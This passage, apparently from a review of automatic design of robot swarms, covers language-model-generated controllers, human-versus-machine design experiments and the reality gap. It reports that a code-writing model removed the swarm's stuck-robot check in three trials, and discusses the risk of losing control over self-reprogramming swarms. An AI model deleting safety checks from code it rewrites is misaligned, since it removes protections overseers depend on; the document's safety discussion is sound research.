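A modular method can only combine behaviours that someone wrote in advance, and it needs a scoring formula for each mission. A large language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text, can work without either. A person describes the mission in ordinary language, and the model writes the controller, including any behaviour the mission requires.

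Recent systems mostly follow the same procedure. The model turns the description into program code or a behaviour tree, which is a controller laid out as a tree of conditions and actions. Software checks the result for errors, a simulator runs it, and a person or another model evaluates the run and identifies needed changes. The accepted version is then loaded onto the robots. *LLM2Swarm* (2024) was an early system of this kind, tested on simulated robots. The system in *Compositional Coordination for Multi‑Robot Teams with Large Language Models* (2025) arranges the mission's tasks in a behaviour tree, then writes Python code for the tasks that are ready to run.

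### GenSwarm, step by step

Ji, Chen and colleagues, in *GenSwarm* (2026), tested their system in thousands of simulated trials. In one demonstration, the user asks the robots to surround a moving "prey" robot by spreading out evenly on a circle with a radius of 1 m. GenSwarm then goes through these steps:

1. A language model extracts constraints from the request. Here it finds six, including a minimum distance from other robots and obstacles.
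2. The model lists the functions that the program will need, with only a name and a description for each. Five of the six functions in this example run on every robot. The other runs once, on a central control station, and assigns each robot an angle on the circle.
3. The model works out which functions depend on which others, and writes the code for the simplest ones first.
4. The model reviews each function against the constraints. Conventional software then looks for programming errors, which the model corrects.
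5. A simulator runs the program, and a second model that can interpret video watches the recording and gives feedback for improving the code.
6. GenSwarm installs the program on the robots over Wi-Fi. The user can still ask for changes, such as a circle of 0.8 m.

Writing the code took about six minutes, installing it about two, and revising it after the user's feedback another two. GenSwarm also decides whether a mission needs the control station. For flocking and gathering, it writes programs that use only local information, but for missions with a fixed shape, it usually has the station assign the robots' places. Robots that get their places from a station are not strictly a swarm, although the station has no role after the mission starts.

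### What the success rates measure

GenSwarm succeeded in 81% of 1,000 simulated trials, 100 for each of ten missions. Each trial started again from the user's instruction. In a second test with six missions and a different language model, it succeeded in 74%. Three other systems based on language models reached 37% to 40%. Without the model that checks the video, GenSwarm still reached 71%, so this check contributed little. Both language models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better.

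A trial counts as a success if the final measurements pass fixed thresholds, some of which are lenient. For the circle, Ji and colleagues compared the robots' average distance from the prey with the desired 1 m. Robots bunched together on one side of the prey would pass, although the user asked for even spacing. For gathering, every robot needs another robot within 1 m, so a swarm scattered across the arena in pairs would also pass. Other thresholds are strict, such as the one for crossing the arena, where the trial fails if a single robot misses its target.

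In a comparison of seven styles of instruction, GenSwarm succeeded in 74% to 78% of trials when the user described both the task and how the robots should do it, and in only 56% or 57% when the user described the task alone. All the other tests used the style that scored 78%, so their success rates are for users who already have an idea of the method, which is part of what a designer would normally contribute. Controllers that experts had tuned by hand performed better on average, although GenSwarm's best programs came close in some missions.

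All these rates come from simulation. The programs also ran on real wheeled robots, but those robots could not sense their surroundings. A motion-capture system tracked them and sent each robot data only about the area within 1 m of it. When Ji and colleagues added noise to these data, performance declined gradually, and the robots remained reasonably stable at low to moderate noise. Software outside the generated code enforced the sensing radius and the maximum speed, so a mistake by the language model could not make a robot exceed either limit.

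### Restricting what the model can write

*CommandSwarm* (Majeed and Majid, 2026) puts tighter limits on the model. A user speaks or types a command in one of several languages, and the system translates it into English. A classifier rejects commands that it classifies as unsafe or outside the swarm's purpose. The language model then receives a list of permitted actions and conditions and has to arrange them into a behaviour tree. Finally, a parser, a conventional program with fixed rules, rejects any tree that is malformed or contains an item not on the list.

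The models were small enough to run on modest hardware. The model that Majeed and Majid selected produced no acceptable trees for 50 test commands when the prompt contained no example. After further training on 2,063 pairs of commands and trees, 72% of its trees were acceptable, rising to 98% when the prompt included two examples.

These figures count only trees that the parser accepted. One sample command tells the robots to wander until they detect a target, approach it, and turn red to signal success. A tree that turned the robots red before they had found anything could pass the parser, because every action in it is permitted. Majeed and Majid also measured how closely the trees resembled reference trees, but they acknowledge that resemblance does not show that a tree does what the user meant.

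They did not test the safety classifier separately, and they leave proof of safe operation to future work. The classifier also checks the command, not the resulting behaviour. A request to gather at a doorway sounds harmless, but the robots could block the exit by carrying it out. Like AutoMoDe's modules, a list of permitted actions prevents some behaviour by individual robots but does not determine what the group will do.

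### Writing new code during the mission

Zhu, Dorigo and Heinrich (2025), in *Online automatic code generation for robot swarms*, had a swarm request a new program when it got stuck. The robots had to move forward in a square formation but started without code for avoiding obstacles. They formed a temporary hierarchy in which sensor data flowed up to one "brain" robot, a role that different robots could take. When the brain robot stopped making progress, it sent an outside language model a description of the swarm, the positions of the robots and obstacles it had detected, and a request to "check what happened and improve my code". The new program then spread from robot to robot.

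The hierarchy makes the model's job much easier because the model can write instructions for the whole formation instead of finding a rule for one robot that will produce the right group behaviour. In 20 simulated trials with 34 robots and 15 obstacles, the swarm completed the mission 17 times. The same request produced different code in different trials, and some versions got the robots through faster than others. In the three failures, the new code had removed the part of the program that detected stuck robots, so the swarm left some behind. Zhu and colleagues suggest a stricter separation between code that can change and code that cannot. Their evidence from real robots is one demonstration with four ground robots and two flying robots tethered to the ceiling.

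In *Auto-HSI* (Nazzari, Cerisara and colleagues, 2026), a person directs the robots with hand gestures. The operator demonstrates each gesture and explains in words how the robots should respond. The language model writes state machines that link the gestures to the behaviours, but never commands the robots directly. In 270 trials, 91.4% of the generated state machines moved the robots' target positions in much the same way as ones designed by hand. Requests for new formation shapes were the hardest, and the rate fell to about 69% when the description of the shape was not detailed. Three operators then used their own gestures to steer 50 simulated e-pucks through three tasks, and completed all 18 trials.

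The operator can also request changes while the swarm is in use. In one demonstration, an operator stopped the robots and asked for two new gestures, one to deform the formation vertically and one horizontally. The software accepted the new code after 62 seconds, having automatically checked only that it was valid, but both gestures had the same effect. When the operator complained, the model corrected one line in another 25 seconds. Nazzari and colleagues gave two demonstrations with real e-pucks, one with four robots and one with six. In both, a central computer tracked the robots and sent them motor commands.

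### A model that makes decisions during the mission

All the models described so far write a program that runs without them. Strobel, Dorigo and Fritz (2026), in *How foundation models will revolutionize robot swarms*, call a model in this role a swarm designer. They call a model a swarm operator if it receives a robot's sensor readings during the mission and chooses what the robot does.

*LLM-Foraging* (Li, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as an operator, within narrow limits. It starts from an existing ant-inspired controller and gives three of its decisions to the model. A robot consults the model after delivering an item, after returning to the centre with nothing, and after searching for 60 seconds without success. In the first two cases, the model can send the robot back to the last place where it found something, along a trail that other robots have marked, or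 off to search at random. In the third, it can tell the robot to continue or return. If the answer is late or isn't one of these options, the original controller decides. This happened three times in 53,189 calls.

In simulation, the swarm collected more items than one running the original controller in 33 of 36 combinations of team size, arena size and layout, by an average of 70%. The advantage was largest (142%) when the items lay in clusters and smallest (19%) when scattered at random. A genetic algorithm had tuned the original controller for only one of the 36 combinations, so most of the comparison measures how well that controller coped with conditions it was not tuned for. Li and colleagues explain that tuning it for all 36 would have taken about 21,600 hours.

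However, LLM-Foraging also did better than its rival in the one combination for which the rival was tuned. That does not establish that the model makes better decisions, because it could also send a robot back to a remembered site after an unsuccessful search, which the original controller does not allow. A simple fixed rule with that option would have been a useful comparison.

Each answer took 6.6 seconds on average, long enough for a robot at its top speed of 0.3 metres per second to travel about 2 metres. That is acceptable for choosing where to search next but far too slow for avoiding collisions, which the conventional part of the controller handles. For an approver, the delay is less of a problem than the lack of a finished program to inspect. The model outputs a reason with every answer, but Li and colleagues only log these reasons, and the robots don't use them. An approver can read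 the list of permitted actions and the fallback rule, but must judge the model's choices between those actions from test runs.

### Differences from designing by search

Generated code is much easier to read than the weights of a neural network, since it has named functions and often comes with an explanation. But it can be longer and less regular than a state machine with four states, and a reader still has to work out how the robots will affect one another. When a swarm installs new code during a mission, people may not have time to read it.

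Ji and colleagues consider their programs highly reproducible, which is true of a finished program but not of the process that writes it. The same request succeeded in some trials and failed in others. Search methods are also random, but a laboratory can repeat a search exactly if it keeps the software and the random seed. It may not be able to repeat a request to an online language model, because the company that runs the model can change or withdraw it. An approver should therefore approve a particular program and treat a newly generated one as untested, even if the request was identical.

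The most important difference is that these systems do not optimise a stated score. GenSwarm used its thresholds only to judge the finished programs. Not optimising a score avoids rewarding a swarm for exploiting a badly written formula, but the robots can still do the wrong thing if the request is vague. Nothing pushes performance towards the best achievable either, because the language model writes one controller and revises it a few times instead of searching for higher scores until a budget runs out.

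If a language model writes a controller without tuning it in thousands of simulated runs, there is little chance that the controller will be fitted to the simulator's errors. By the bias-variance argument, it should therefore lose relatively little performance on real robots. The demonstrations with real robots can't test this, because they are too few and rely too much on external tracking. There is much more evidence from real robots about modular methods such as Chocolate.

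### One direct comparison with AutoMoDe

None of the studies of GenSwarm, CommandSwarm, LLM-Foraging and the two systems that write code during operation compares its system with AutoMoDe or neuroevolution. The only direct comparison with AutoMoDe appears to be a master's thesis, *Training LLMs to translate Mission Descriptions in Natural Language into Controller* (Jandeleit, 2025), and there seems to be none with neuroevolution. Jandeleit used Maple, the AutoMoDe method that produces behaviour trees, to design controllers for about 2,600 variations of four missions. He then trained a small language model with 7 billion parameters on 1,575 of these examples to write a tree from a description of the mission.

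In simulation, Maple was clearly better at foraging, with best scores about twice as high. It was also better at gathering, where the language model reached top scores less often. There was no significant difference in the other two missions, forming a line between two places and spreading out over an area. But the model's usual solution for spreading out was to leave the robots where they started. This can score well because the formula measures positions relative to the swarm's own centre, but Jandeleit doubts that a user would want it. Some of the model's trees were also invalid and crashed the simulator, although this was rare with the training set used for the comparison.

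The model learned by imitating Maple, so the result is weak evidence of how a larger model would perform if it were free to write its own code. The model did show some ability to generalise. In *Master Thesis*, a web page about the project, Jandeleit gives an example in which a version trained without gathering missions wrote a tree that brought 14 simulated robots together on a black circle. Maple would have needed a scoring formula and a new search, for which Jandeleit allowed about two and a half hours per mission.

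### The case for foundation models and the concern about control

Strobel and colleagues favor foundation models (language models and similar networks trained on images or video) mainly because they are flexible. Designers cannot foresee everything a swarm will meet outside the laboratory. If robots came across a collapsed building, for example, a foundation model could have them search for victims, even though nobody had programmed them to do so. People without technical training could also instruct the swarm, and could follow the robots' messages to one another if these were in ordinary language.

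Strobel and colleagues' argument is about what such swarms could do, and they acknowledge obstacles. Foundation models are not usually trained to work out how the rules of single robots produce a group behaviour. Designers may also have to shift from writing controllers to writing good prompts, as GenSwarm's results with different instructions suggest. Strobel and colleagues propose checking generated code for errors, then testing the group's behaviour, then looking for weaknesses that would let an attacker take over the swarm. A person can inspect code written before deployment, but writing code during the mission gives up that inspection to make the swarm more adaptable. As a compromise, they suggest templates in which the model can change only a few settings.

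Their greatest concern is that more autonomy will leave people with less control. A model's output is partly random, so nobody can guarantee that the swarm will behave as expected. A malicious user or a compromised robot might also reprogram other robots by sending them messages. In the worst case, they warn, people could lose control of swarms that keep generating new behaviours. They recommend human supervision, lists of permitted commands, and blocking the model's access to critical parts of the robot, such as the communication system. In an armed swarm, those parts would have to include the software that enforces the assigned area and the rules for using weapons. In three trials by Zhu and colleagues, the model removed the check for stuck robots, although the swarm had sent only a general request for better code.

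## Comparing automatic methods with human designers

A few experiments at IRIDIA provide the evidence that a search algorithm can design a swarm better than a person can. *An Experiment in Automatic Design of Robot Swarms* (Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues, 2014) reports the first, which compared Vanilla and EvoStick with five human experts. The paper describes it as the first controlled comparison of automatic and manual design in swarm robotics, and the later experiments reuse much of its protocol.

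### Five experts and five tasks

The experts were doctoral candidates with about two years' experience of swarm robotics. Each invented a task, wrote a controller for a second task with complete freedom, and built a controller for a third using only Vanilla's twelve modules. The roles rotated so that nobody solved their own task.

Each task had to suit a swarm of 20 e-pucks working for 120 seconds in the twelve-sided arena. The task's inventor could add up to three patches of black or white floor, five obstacles and a lamp, and had to supply a scoring formula. At this stage, the experts did not know which design methods the study would compare. They had not worked on Vanilla, and although they knew it used ready-made modules, they did not know which ones.

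The free designers wrote C++ code, starting from a skeleton program that left the robots motionless. They could consult the internet and reuse their own old code. The restricted designers used a simple language to describe a state machine that had to stay within Vanilla's size limits. All designers had four hours per task and could watch simulated runs and see the scores, but they could not try a controller on a real robot.

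Vanilla and EvoStick each had 200,000 simulated runs per task, equivalent to 278 days of swarm operation. These took about 2 hours and 20 minutes on a cluster with 400 processor cores. A person watching at normal speed could see at most 120 runs in four hours, although the designers could speed up the display or switch it off. However, a person can see why a run went wrong, while the search algorithms received only the score.

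Each of the 20 finished controllers then ran ten times on the real robots, in random order so that ageing batteries would not favour one method.

| Task | What the robots had to do | Outcome on real robots |
|---|---|---|
| Shelter with constrained access | Gather in a shelter open on one side | Restricted experts and Vanilla did better than free experts and EvoStick |
| Largest covering network | Stay connected while covering as much ground as possible | Restricted experts and EvoStick did best, followed by Vanilla and then the free experts |
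| Coverage with forbidden areas | Spread out, avoiding three black circles | All four were within a few centimetres of one another |
| Surface and perimeter coverage | Cover a white square and the edge of a black circle | EvoStick did significantly worse than the other three, which were about equal |
| Aggregation with ambient cues | Gather on a black circle, with a lamp and a white circle as landmarks | Vanilla did slightly better than both groups of experts and significantly better than EvoStick |

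Over all five tasks, the restricted experts came first and Vanilla second, a significant difference. EvoStick and the free experts were significantly behind both.

The network task, in which EvoStick beat Vanilla, goes against the overall pattern. Two robots counted as connected if they were less than 25 cm apart, and the score was the area that the largest connected group covered. The free expert's controller also finished behind EvoStick's, and both it and Vanilla's transferred badly to the real robots. In the task with the square and the circle, however, four of EvoStick's ten runs failed completely, with no robot on the square or none on the edge of the circle. The overall result uses only ranks, so it gives these failures no more weight than differences of a few centimetres in the forbidden-areas task.

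### Why restrictions helped people

The controllers that experts designed without restrictions scored well in simulation, but their performance dropped much more on the real robots than that of the restricted ones. Francesca and colleagues had expected the experts to do their best work when free to follow their own ideas. The larger drop fits the bias-variance argument and extends it to human designers. An expert who adjusts a program until it works in the simulator can also fit it to the simulator's errors, and coarse modules leave less room for that kind of adjustment.

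The experiment doesn't rule out other explanations. All the experts worked freely on the first day and with modules on the second, when they had four hours' practice on another task. Practice alone is a weak explanation, because more time in the same simulator would teach them little about real robots. A stronger alternative is that the modules contained code that had already worked on real e-pucks, whereas the experts had to write much of their own code in an afternoon when working freely. Researchers could have tested the effect of practice by having some experts start with the modules, and the effect of the existing code by giving another group the modules' source code and permission to change it.

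### The 2015 follow-up

Vanilla and the restricted experts had used the same modules, so Francesca and colleagues attributed Vanilla's second place to its search algorithm and developed Chocolate in response. In a follow-up study, they used Chocolate to design controllers for the same five tasks and compared it with Vanilla and the restricted experts in 150 new runs on real robots.

Chocolate beat Vanilla and was significantly better than the restricted experts overall. It was significantly better than the experts at the two gathering tasks and about level with them at the network and forbidden-areas tasks. Its lead in the task with the square and the circle was not significant.

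The team had seen Vanilla's results on the five tasks before building Chocolate, while the experts had no second attempt. This probably mattered little, since the new search algorithm ran with its default settings. Chocolate was never compared directly with the free experts. The claim that it outperforms them is an inference from its win over the restricted experts, who had earlier beaten the free ones.

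The follow-up reused the old controllers of Vanilla and the restricted experts, so it unintentionally tested how repeatable such results are. The robots had new firmware and some wear, and the arena was in a different place. In 2014, Vanilla's controller for the shelter task transferred satisfactorily to the real robots. In the follow-up, the same controller performed significantly worse on real robots than in simulation, and significantly worse than the restricted expert's controller. Ten runs in one laboratory set-up are therefore an unreliable basis for ranking two controllers on a single task.

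### Habanero and ten designers

*Automatic design of stigmergy-based behaviours for robot swarms* (Salman, Garzón Ramos and Birattari, 2024) describes a larger comparison, on missions that few designers have experience with. Eight e-pucks coordinated by leaving artificial pheromone trails, as ants do. Each robot shone ultraviolet light on a coated floor, which turned from white to magenta where lit and faded back in about 50 seconds. The robots detected the trails with onboard cameras.

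Ten people, from bachelor's students to postdoctoral researchers, each designed a controller for each of four missions, with four hours per mission. Seven of them had worked with real robots before. All ten had to use the modules of Habanero, the automatic method under test. Habanero and EvoPheromone, a version of EvoStick for these robots, each produced ten controllers per mission, with 100,000 simulated runs for each controller. A random walk served as the lower bound. Counting the random walk as ten controllers per mission, there were 160 controllers, and each ran once in simulation and once on the real robots.

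| Mission | What the robots had to do | Habanero and people in simulation | Habanero and people on real robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregation | Gather anywhere | Level | Habanero better |
| Decision making | Gather in a blue region, worth twice as much as a green one, and stay when the coloured lights go out | Level | Habanero better |
| Rendezvous point | Pass through a narrow gate, gather in the green region and stay when the lights go out | Level | Habanero better |
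| Stop | Keep moving until a blue light appears, then stand still | Level | Level |

All the differences in the last column are significant, and Habanero also ranked first overall on the real robots. The human designers came second, significantly ahead of EvoPheromone and the random walk. Habanero's designs did not score higher than the human ones in simulation, so its whole advantage came from its scores dropping less from simulation to the real robots. The bias-variance argument, at least in its simple form, cannot explain this, because the human designers had the same modules and limits as Habanero.

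The aggregation mission shows most clearly what went wrong with the human designs. The robots could not sense one another directly and could find each other only by their trails. The human designers made the robots lay pheromone continuously, expecting the whole swarm to gather in one place. This worked in simulation, but the real robots got trapped in local build-ups of pheromone and formed separate clusters. A robot could detect only whether pheromone was present, not how strong it was or which robot had left it, so a robot that marked the floor continuously could get trapped by its own trail. Habanero's robots laid pheromone in short bursts and kept searching for marks that others had left. This produced a few isolated spots of pheromone, and the robots gathered around them.

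Salman and colleagues do not identify which difference between simulated and real trails caused the trouble, and they say their experiment cannot explain how the choice of modules affected the scores. One possibility is that a search that scores its candidates from many starting positions is more likely than a person who has watched a few successful runs to reject a strategy that only just works.

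EvoPheromone's results show that automatic design does not by itself ensure good performance. In the stop mission, the blue light always appeared between 70 and 90 seconds after the start. Some EvoPheromone swarms learned this timing, drifted to the walls and came to rest there at about the right moment, without reacting to the light. In the rendezvous mission, the robots found the gate in simulation by following the walls, but the real robots got stuck on the walls and did worse than the random walk.

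### Signals that people missed, and signals that the search missed

In the simulated shepherding missions of Garzón Ramos and Birattari, both automatic methods beat human designers overall across nine combinations of mission and sheep behaviour. The three designers used the same modules as Pistacchio, so the better strategies were available to them. They mostly had the shepherds push the sheep by moving within 3 cm of them, although a coloured light worked from 40 cm away. The designers had to learn by experiment how the sheep reacted, and a search with 100,000 simulated runs has its greatest advantage in that kind of task.

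The opposite happened in *AutoMoDe-Cedrata* (Kuckling, van Pelt and Birattari, 2022), which tested Cedrata, a modular method that builds behaviour trees. The robots could broadcast six signals with no preset meaning. In one mission, 20 robots had to gather in an area of which they could perceive only a black spot at the centre. All four human designers used signals, although none of them had worked with behaviour trees before. Cedrata used signals in only four of ten designs when allowed 200,000 simulated runs, in one of ten with 100,000, and in none with 50,000 or fewer. Two variants with other search algorithms never used them.

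In a second mission, the robots had to stop once one of them found a white spot. People again used signals and got the best scores. None of the automatic designs used signals. Their robots spread out, which made it likely that one would cross the spot, and then slowed down so much that they often counted as stationary. Kuckling, van Pelt and Birattari (2021) also report a foraging mission in which neither people nor the search algorithms found a way to use signals that worked better than wandering at random. All these results come from simulation and pseudo-reality, a second simulation model that differs from the one used for design.

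Kuckling and colleagues suspect that the search struggled because communication needs both a signal and a matching response, and neither is useful without the other. A person can plan the two together, but a search has to find the combination by chance. In the shepherding missions, the sheep already reacted to coloured lights, so the search only had to find the signals.

Whether the automatic search or the human designer does better may also depend on how the modules were written. In Habanero, every behaviour has a setting for laying pheromone, so many random candidates leave trails from the start of the search. In Cedrata, a robot has to stand still and run a separate behaviour to send a signal.

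### What a fair comparison has to control

In the 2014 protocol, every method used the same robot, list of sensor readings and commands, simulator and scoring formulas. Vanilla and EvoStick were already published, and the team did not adapt them to the new tasks. An overhead tracking system computed the scores, which left little room for favouritism. Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues (2014) put the data and videos online.

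A weakness of this protocol is that it tested one controller per method and task. Scores vary partly because a method produces better and worse designs, with variance *D*, and partly because runs of the same design differ, with variance *R*. The average of ten runs then has a variance of

- *D* + *R*/10 if all ten runs use one design
- (*D* + *R*)/10 if each run uses a different design.

Suppose *D* and *R* are both 9. The standard deviation of the average is then about 3.1 in the first case and 1.3 in the second, for the same amount of work with the robots. Running one controller ten times gives a good estimate of that controller's performance, but a poor estimate of how well the method or person behind it performs in general. Habanero's protocol used ten designs from each method, and from ten different people, so its result is better evidence about design methods in general. In the shepherding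 study, the automatic methods produced ten designs per scenario, while the human side had only one, which was run ten times.

The choice of missions can also favour one side. In 2014, the people who invented the missions did not know which methods would compete. Salman and colleagues chose Habanero's missions themselves because there were no established benchmarks, and they picked missions where pheromone trails would help.

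### Whether machines design better swarms

Advanced Science News wrote in 2024 that earlier studies had shown automatic design outperforming human designers "for certain tasks". The evidence does not support a much stronger claim. Francesca and colleagues state that five researchers from one group cannot represent all swarm experts, and that Chocolate beat these particular researchers under the conditions tested.

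Their choice of doctoral candidates can be defended. Francesca and colleagues report that doctoral students programmed the swarms in 72 of the 78 swarm robotics articles that IRIDIA published between 2010 and 2014. The experts were therefore typical of the people who wrote swarm controllers, at least in that laboratory. They don't represent engineers with ten years' experience and a single product to perfect, whom no experiment has tested.

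The four-hour limit matters for the same reason. It was somewhat longer than the computers' 2 hours and 20 minutes, but it is still too short for a person who needs a day to understand a task. The limit also leaves out the time that people had spent writing the modules. This doesn't affect the comparison between Chocolate and the restricted experts, who both received the modules ready-made, but it puts the free experts at a disadvantage. Francesca and colleagues planned to study how design time affects both sides, but no such study seems to have appeared.

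The ban on trials with real robots applied to everyone, but it probably handicapped the human designers more. A designer who had watched the real robots settle into separate clusters could have made them lay less pheromone and tried again. The ban is realistic for Fiorella, who has no time for trials. But an engineer with access to the robots would normally test on them, and the experiments provide no evidence that a search algorithm would win if both sides could learn from real runs.

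The missions were also small and judged only by score, with at most 20 robots working on a flat floor for a few minutes. Salman and colleagues caution that they cannot tell from their missions whether automatic methods would cope with more complex ones. None of the experiments required the designers to guarantee a limit, such as never entering a forbidden area. A person can deliberately write such a rule into the program, whereas an automatic search only optimizes the score. Someone choosing a design method for armed drones would want to see how the methods compare at guaranteeing such limits before looking at any of the comparisons above.

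The most serious gap is that nobody outside IRIDIA appears to have repeated these experiments. The people who ran them had also built most of the automatic methods tested, and the five experts from 2014 co-authored the papers reporting that automatic design outperformed them. The neutral tasks and automatic scoring reduce the risk of bias, but they can't show whether designers trained elsewhere, with different habits and robots, would do better. Comparisons of any kind are rare in the field. *Automatic Design of Robot Swarms* noted in 2016 that studies proposing new methods do not typically compare them with existing ones. Ligot's later doctoral thesis still described most of the literature as a collection of feasibility studies, without a suitable protocol for comparing fully automatic methods.

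## Moving the controller from simulation to real robots

In several of these comparisons, design methods that performed equally well in simulation performed differently on real robots. The first test of AutoMoDe, published in 2014, had already found that the ranking of methods can change on real robots. Vanilla and EvoStick designed controllers for two missions, gathering and foraging. Each method produced 20 controllers for each budget of simulated runs, and each controller ran once on the robots. EvoStick's networks could outscore Vanilla's state machines in simulation, but they did worse in reality. Researchers call this reversal a rank inversion. Because of it, a designer who relies on simulation may choose the wrong controller, as well as misjudge how well it will perform.

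EvoStick is a very simple form of neuroevolution, but Hasselmann and colleagues found in 2021 that more advanced forms produced controllers that transferred no better to real robots. They also compared the networks with Chocolate and with robots that move at random.

### Nine ways of evolving a network, and a random walk

The study covered nine variants of neuroevolution: EvoStick, two versions each of CMA-ES and xNES (with and without a hidden layer), and four versions of NEAT. Each variant produced ten controllers for each of five missions, for a total of 450 networks. Chocolate produced another 50 controllers for comparison. Four of the missions were gathering in a shelter, homing, foraging and the directional gate. In the fifth, the 20 robots had to gather on one of two black areas, and the score counted the robots in whichever area held more.

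All the methods used the same simulator and the same number of simulated runs. They also added noise to the simulation models and started each run from random positions, the two standard precautions against the reality gap.

Hasselmann and colleagues added a random walk as a lower bound. Each robot drove straight until it met an obstacle, turned on the spot for a random time, and drove on. Nobody had tuned this behaviour for any mission, so the researchers regarded a design method that could not beat it as a major failure.

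In simulation, the networks did about as well as Chocolate's controllers, and sometimes better. All nine variants were significantly better than the random walk. On the real robots, all nine were significantly worse than Chocolate and only marginally better than the random walk. Chocolate's scores also fell, but by much less, and the random walk scored about the same as in simulation.

The study combined results across missions using a scale on which 0 was the worst result any method achieved on the real robots and 1 was the best. Many simulated scores were above 1, so predictions based only on simulation would often have been higher than any real swarm's score.

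### What went wrong on the floor

Maps of where the robots spent their time show that those with neural networks behaved differently in reality, forming clusters, mostly against the walls. Hasselmann and colleagues think the simulator models friction too crudely. Simulated robots slip along the walls and past one another, while real ones get stuck.

In simulation, robots in the evolved swarms drove in orderly circles. Some real robots did too, but others drove in squashed, irregular loops. This is probably because real e-pucks differ slightly in their sensors and motors, whereas the simulator treats them as identical.

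A small error in wheel speed can greatly change a robot's path. For example, a hypothetical robot with wheels 5 cm apart, rolling at 10 and 12 cm per second, drives in a circle with a radius of 27.5 cm. If the faster wheel runs 5% slow, the radius grows to about 38 cm. A robot with this fault could miss a food source that the others pass on every lap, and it would also cross their path.

Both problems got worse where robots crowded together, and other studies have also found that the gap between simulation and reality is largest where robots meet. On Kraus and Kuckling's real TurtleBots, the protective layer made gathering worse but had no significant effect on standing still or spreading out, two missions in which the robots seldom came close to one another. A simulator can therefore reproduce a single robot quite well and still predict a swarm of twenty poorly.

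### Does the random walk prove overfitting?

The differences between simulation and reality were the same for every controller in the study, but some controllers lost much more performance than others. Hasselmann and colleagues conclude that the simulator is reasonably accurate and that the loss comes mainly from overfitting, as expected from the bias-variance argument. The random walk kept its score because it had not been optimized in the simulator.

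The comparison with Chocolate is stronger evidence for this explanation than the comparison with the random walk. A swarm that moves at random already scores poorly, so it has little performance to lose. Its robots also turn away from walls and from one another, which probably keeps them out of situations that the simulator models inaccurately. A precise behaviour might lose performance on real robots even if nobody had optimised it, so a better control would be a handwritten controller that needs accurate movement but nobody has adjusted in the simulator.

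There is some evidence that a swarm can lose performance on real robots even when its controller was not trained. *Experimental Setup and Software Pipeline to Evaluate Optimization based Autonomous Multi-Robot Search* describes tests of Bayes-Swarm (2025), an algorithm that robots use to plan where to search next. In the physical tests, several robots kept heading for similar places and wasted time avoiding one another, a delay that simulations often leave out. The researchers changed the formula meant to keep the robots' destinations apart. Overfitting cannot easily explain this loss, so it is probably only part of the reason for the reality gap.

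### How far the 2021 result reaches

The study is the strongest evidence against evolved networks in swarm robotics, but it comes from IRIDIA, the laboratory that developed Chocolate. It used one type of small robot, the one Chocolate's modules were written for. Another laboratory with a different robot might find a smaller difference between Chocolate and evolved networks.

The networks also had no protection against overfitting apart from noise and random starts. Hasselmann and colleagues consider regularisation, a set of machine-learning techniques that stop a model from fitting its training conditions too closely, the most promising way to improve neuroevolution. Their result therefore applies to the methods as people normally used them in 2021, and does not show how well a regularised network could perform.

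Some swarms with learned controllers had already worked outside simulation, such as the ten boats of Duarte and colleagues and the small drones of Batra and colleagues. In 2025, Kegeleirs and Birattari found few convincing experiments with reinforcement learning on real swarms, and suspected that this method also had trouble with the reality gap. Several newer systems suggest that their judgement was too pessimistic.

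### Learned controllers on real robots in 2025 and 2026

In *Asymmetric physics enables efficient learning in quadrupedal robot swarms*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a controller for four-legged robots that each have one forward-facing depth camera and do not communicate. Each robot is given only its own destination. One network turns the camera image into a desired speed and direction, and another turns those into leg movements.

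During training, a realistic simulator computes how the robots move and collide. A much simpler model, which treats each robot as a moving point, is used only to calculate how the navigation network's weights should change. Trained this way, the controller reached the same final reward as one trained with PPO, with 2% as much simulated experience.

The same controller ran without further training on up to six real robots in five places, including a forest, a cluttered room and a gap wide enough for one robot. On a narrow bridge, two teams of three met head-on and passed each other by keeping to the right, which nobody had programmed. The runs on real robots were demonstrations, and the success rates come from simulation. All 128 robots got through a simulated maze, and fewer than 3% failed in groups of up to 512. A network trained with only one robot did worse in crowds, and more of its robots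 fell over, so training each robot to avoid obstacles was not enough to prepare it for the other robots.

Drones have produced similar results. *LEARN* (2025) reports near-zero collision rates for six palm-sized Crazyflie drones and reliable flight through gaps as narrow as 0.2 m. In *Decentralized End-to-End Multi-AAV Pursuit Using Predictive Spatio-Temporal Observation via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), drones using a controller trained only in simulation surrounded a fleeing drone outdoors, among obstacles. The pursuers received the fleeing drone's position from a shared positioning system instead of detecting it themselves, which made the task easier.

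These demonstrations show that learned controllers can work on real robots, but they do not overturn the 2021 comparison. In most of the tasks, each robot had its own destination, whereas each e-puck had to contribute to a group result without knowing where to go. The robots also had better sensors and more computing power than the e-pucks. Researchers who build one system for one task can keep adjusting the training until the system works, which the rules of automatic design forbid. None of these systems was tested against a modular method such as Chocolate on the same mission.

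The number of trials also matters, and studies of single drones tend to count trials more carefully. *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes ten real flights for each combination of speed and terrain, with no failures in the two easier terrains. However, a drone that fails in a quarter of its flights would still succeed ten times in a row about 6% of the time.

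*OmniRisk* (2026) reports 50 flights per condition in which a drone tried to dodge objects thrown at it. The success rate was lowest for a foam basketball, at 86% indoors and 82% outdoors, because the ball reflected too little for the sensor to track it reliably. With only a few flights, the experimenters could easily have missed this weakness.

Many new methods, including the camera-based controllers of Díez and Aznar, have not yet run on real robots.

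### Adding noise and varying the simulator

The most common remedy is to vary the simulation so that the search cannot rely on its details. Designers add noise to the simulated sensors and motors, or change properties such as mass and friction from run to run, which is known as domain randomisation. A controller that works only at one exact friction value will then score badly in most runs.

Controllers trained with noise have both succeeded and failed on real robots. *Safe and Scalable Multi-Drone Payload Transport via CBF-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes drones that carry a load together. Their training included errors of up to 5% in position and 30% in velocity, and the controller transferred to real drones without retraining. The networks in the 2021 study also trained with noise but failed. One possible reason is that designers can only vary what the simulator contains.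 If it doesn't model robots jamming against a wall, adding sensor noise will not produce that behavior.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared domain randomisation with three other approaches on two real wheeled robots in *IDEA*. Two of the other approaches, RMA and HIM, use the real robot's recent history to adapt the controller to it. The third, IDEA, is their own. Its network can only choose from a short list of actions, such as "20 cm ahead", and a conventional feedback controller keeps correcting the wheels until the robot has carried out the action. The table gives the share of ten real runs that ended without a collision or a timeout.

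| Method | Open floor | Scattered obstacles | Narrow gate | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 30% | 70% | 40% | 0% |
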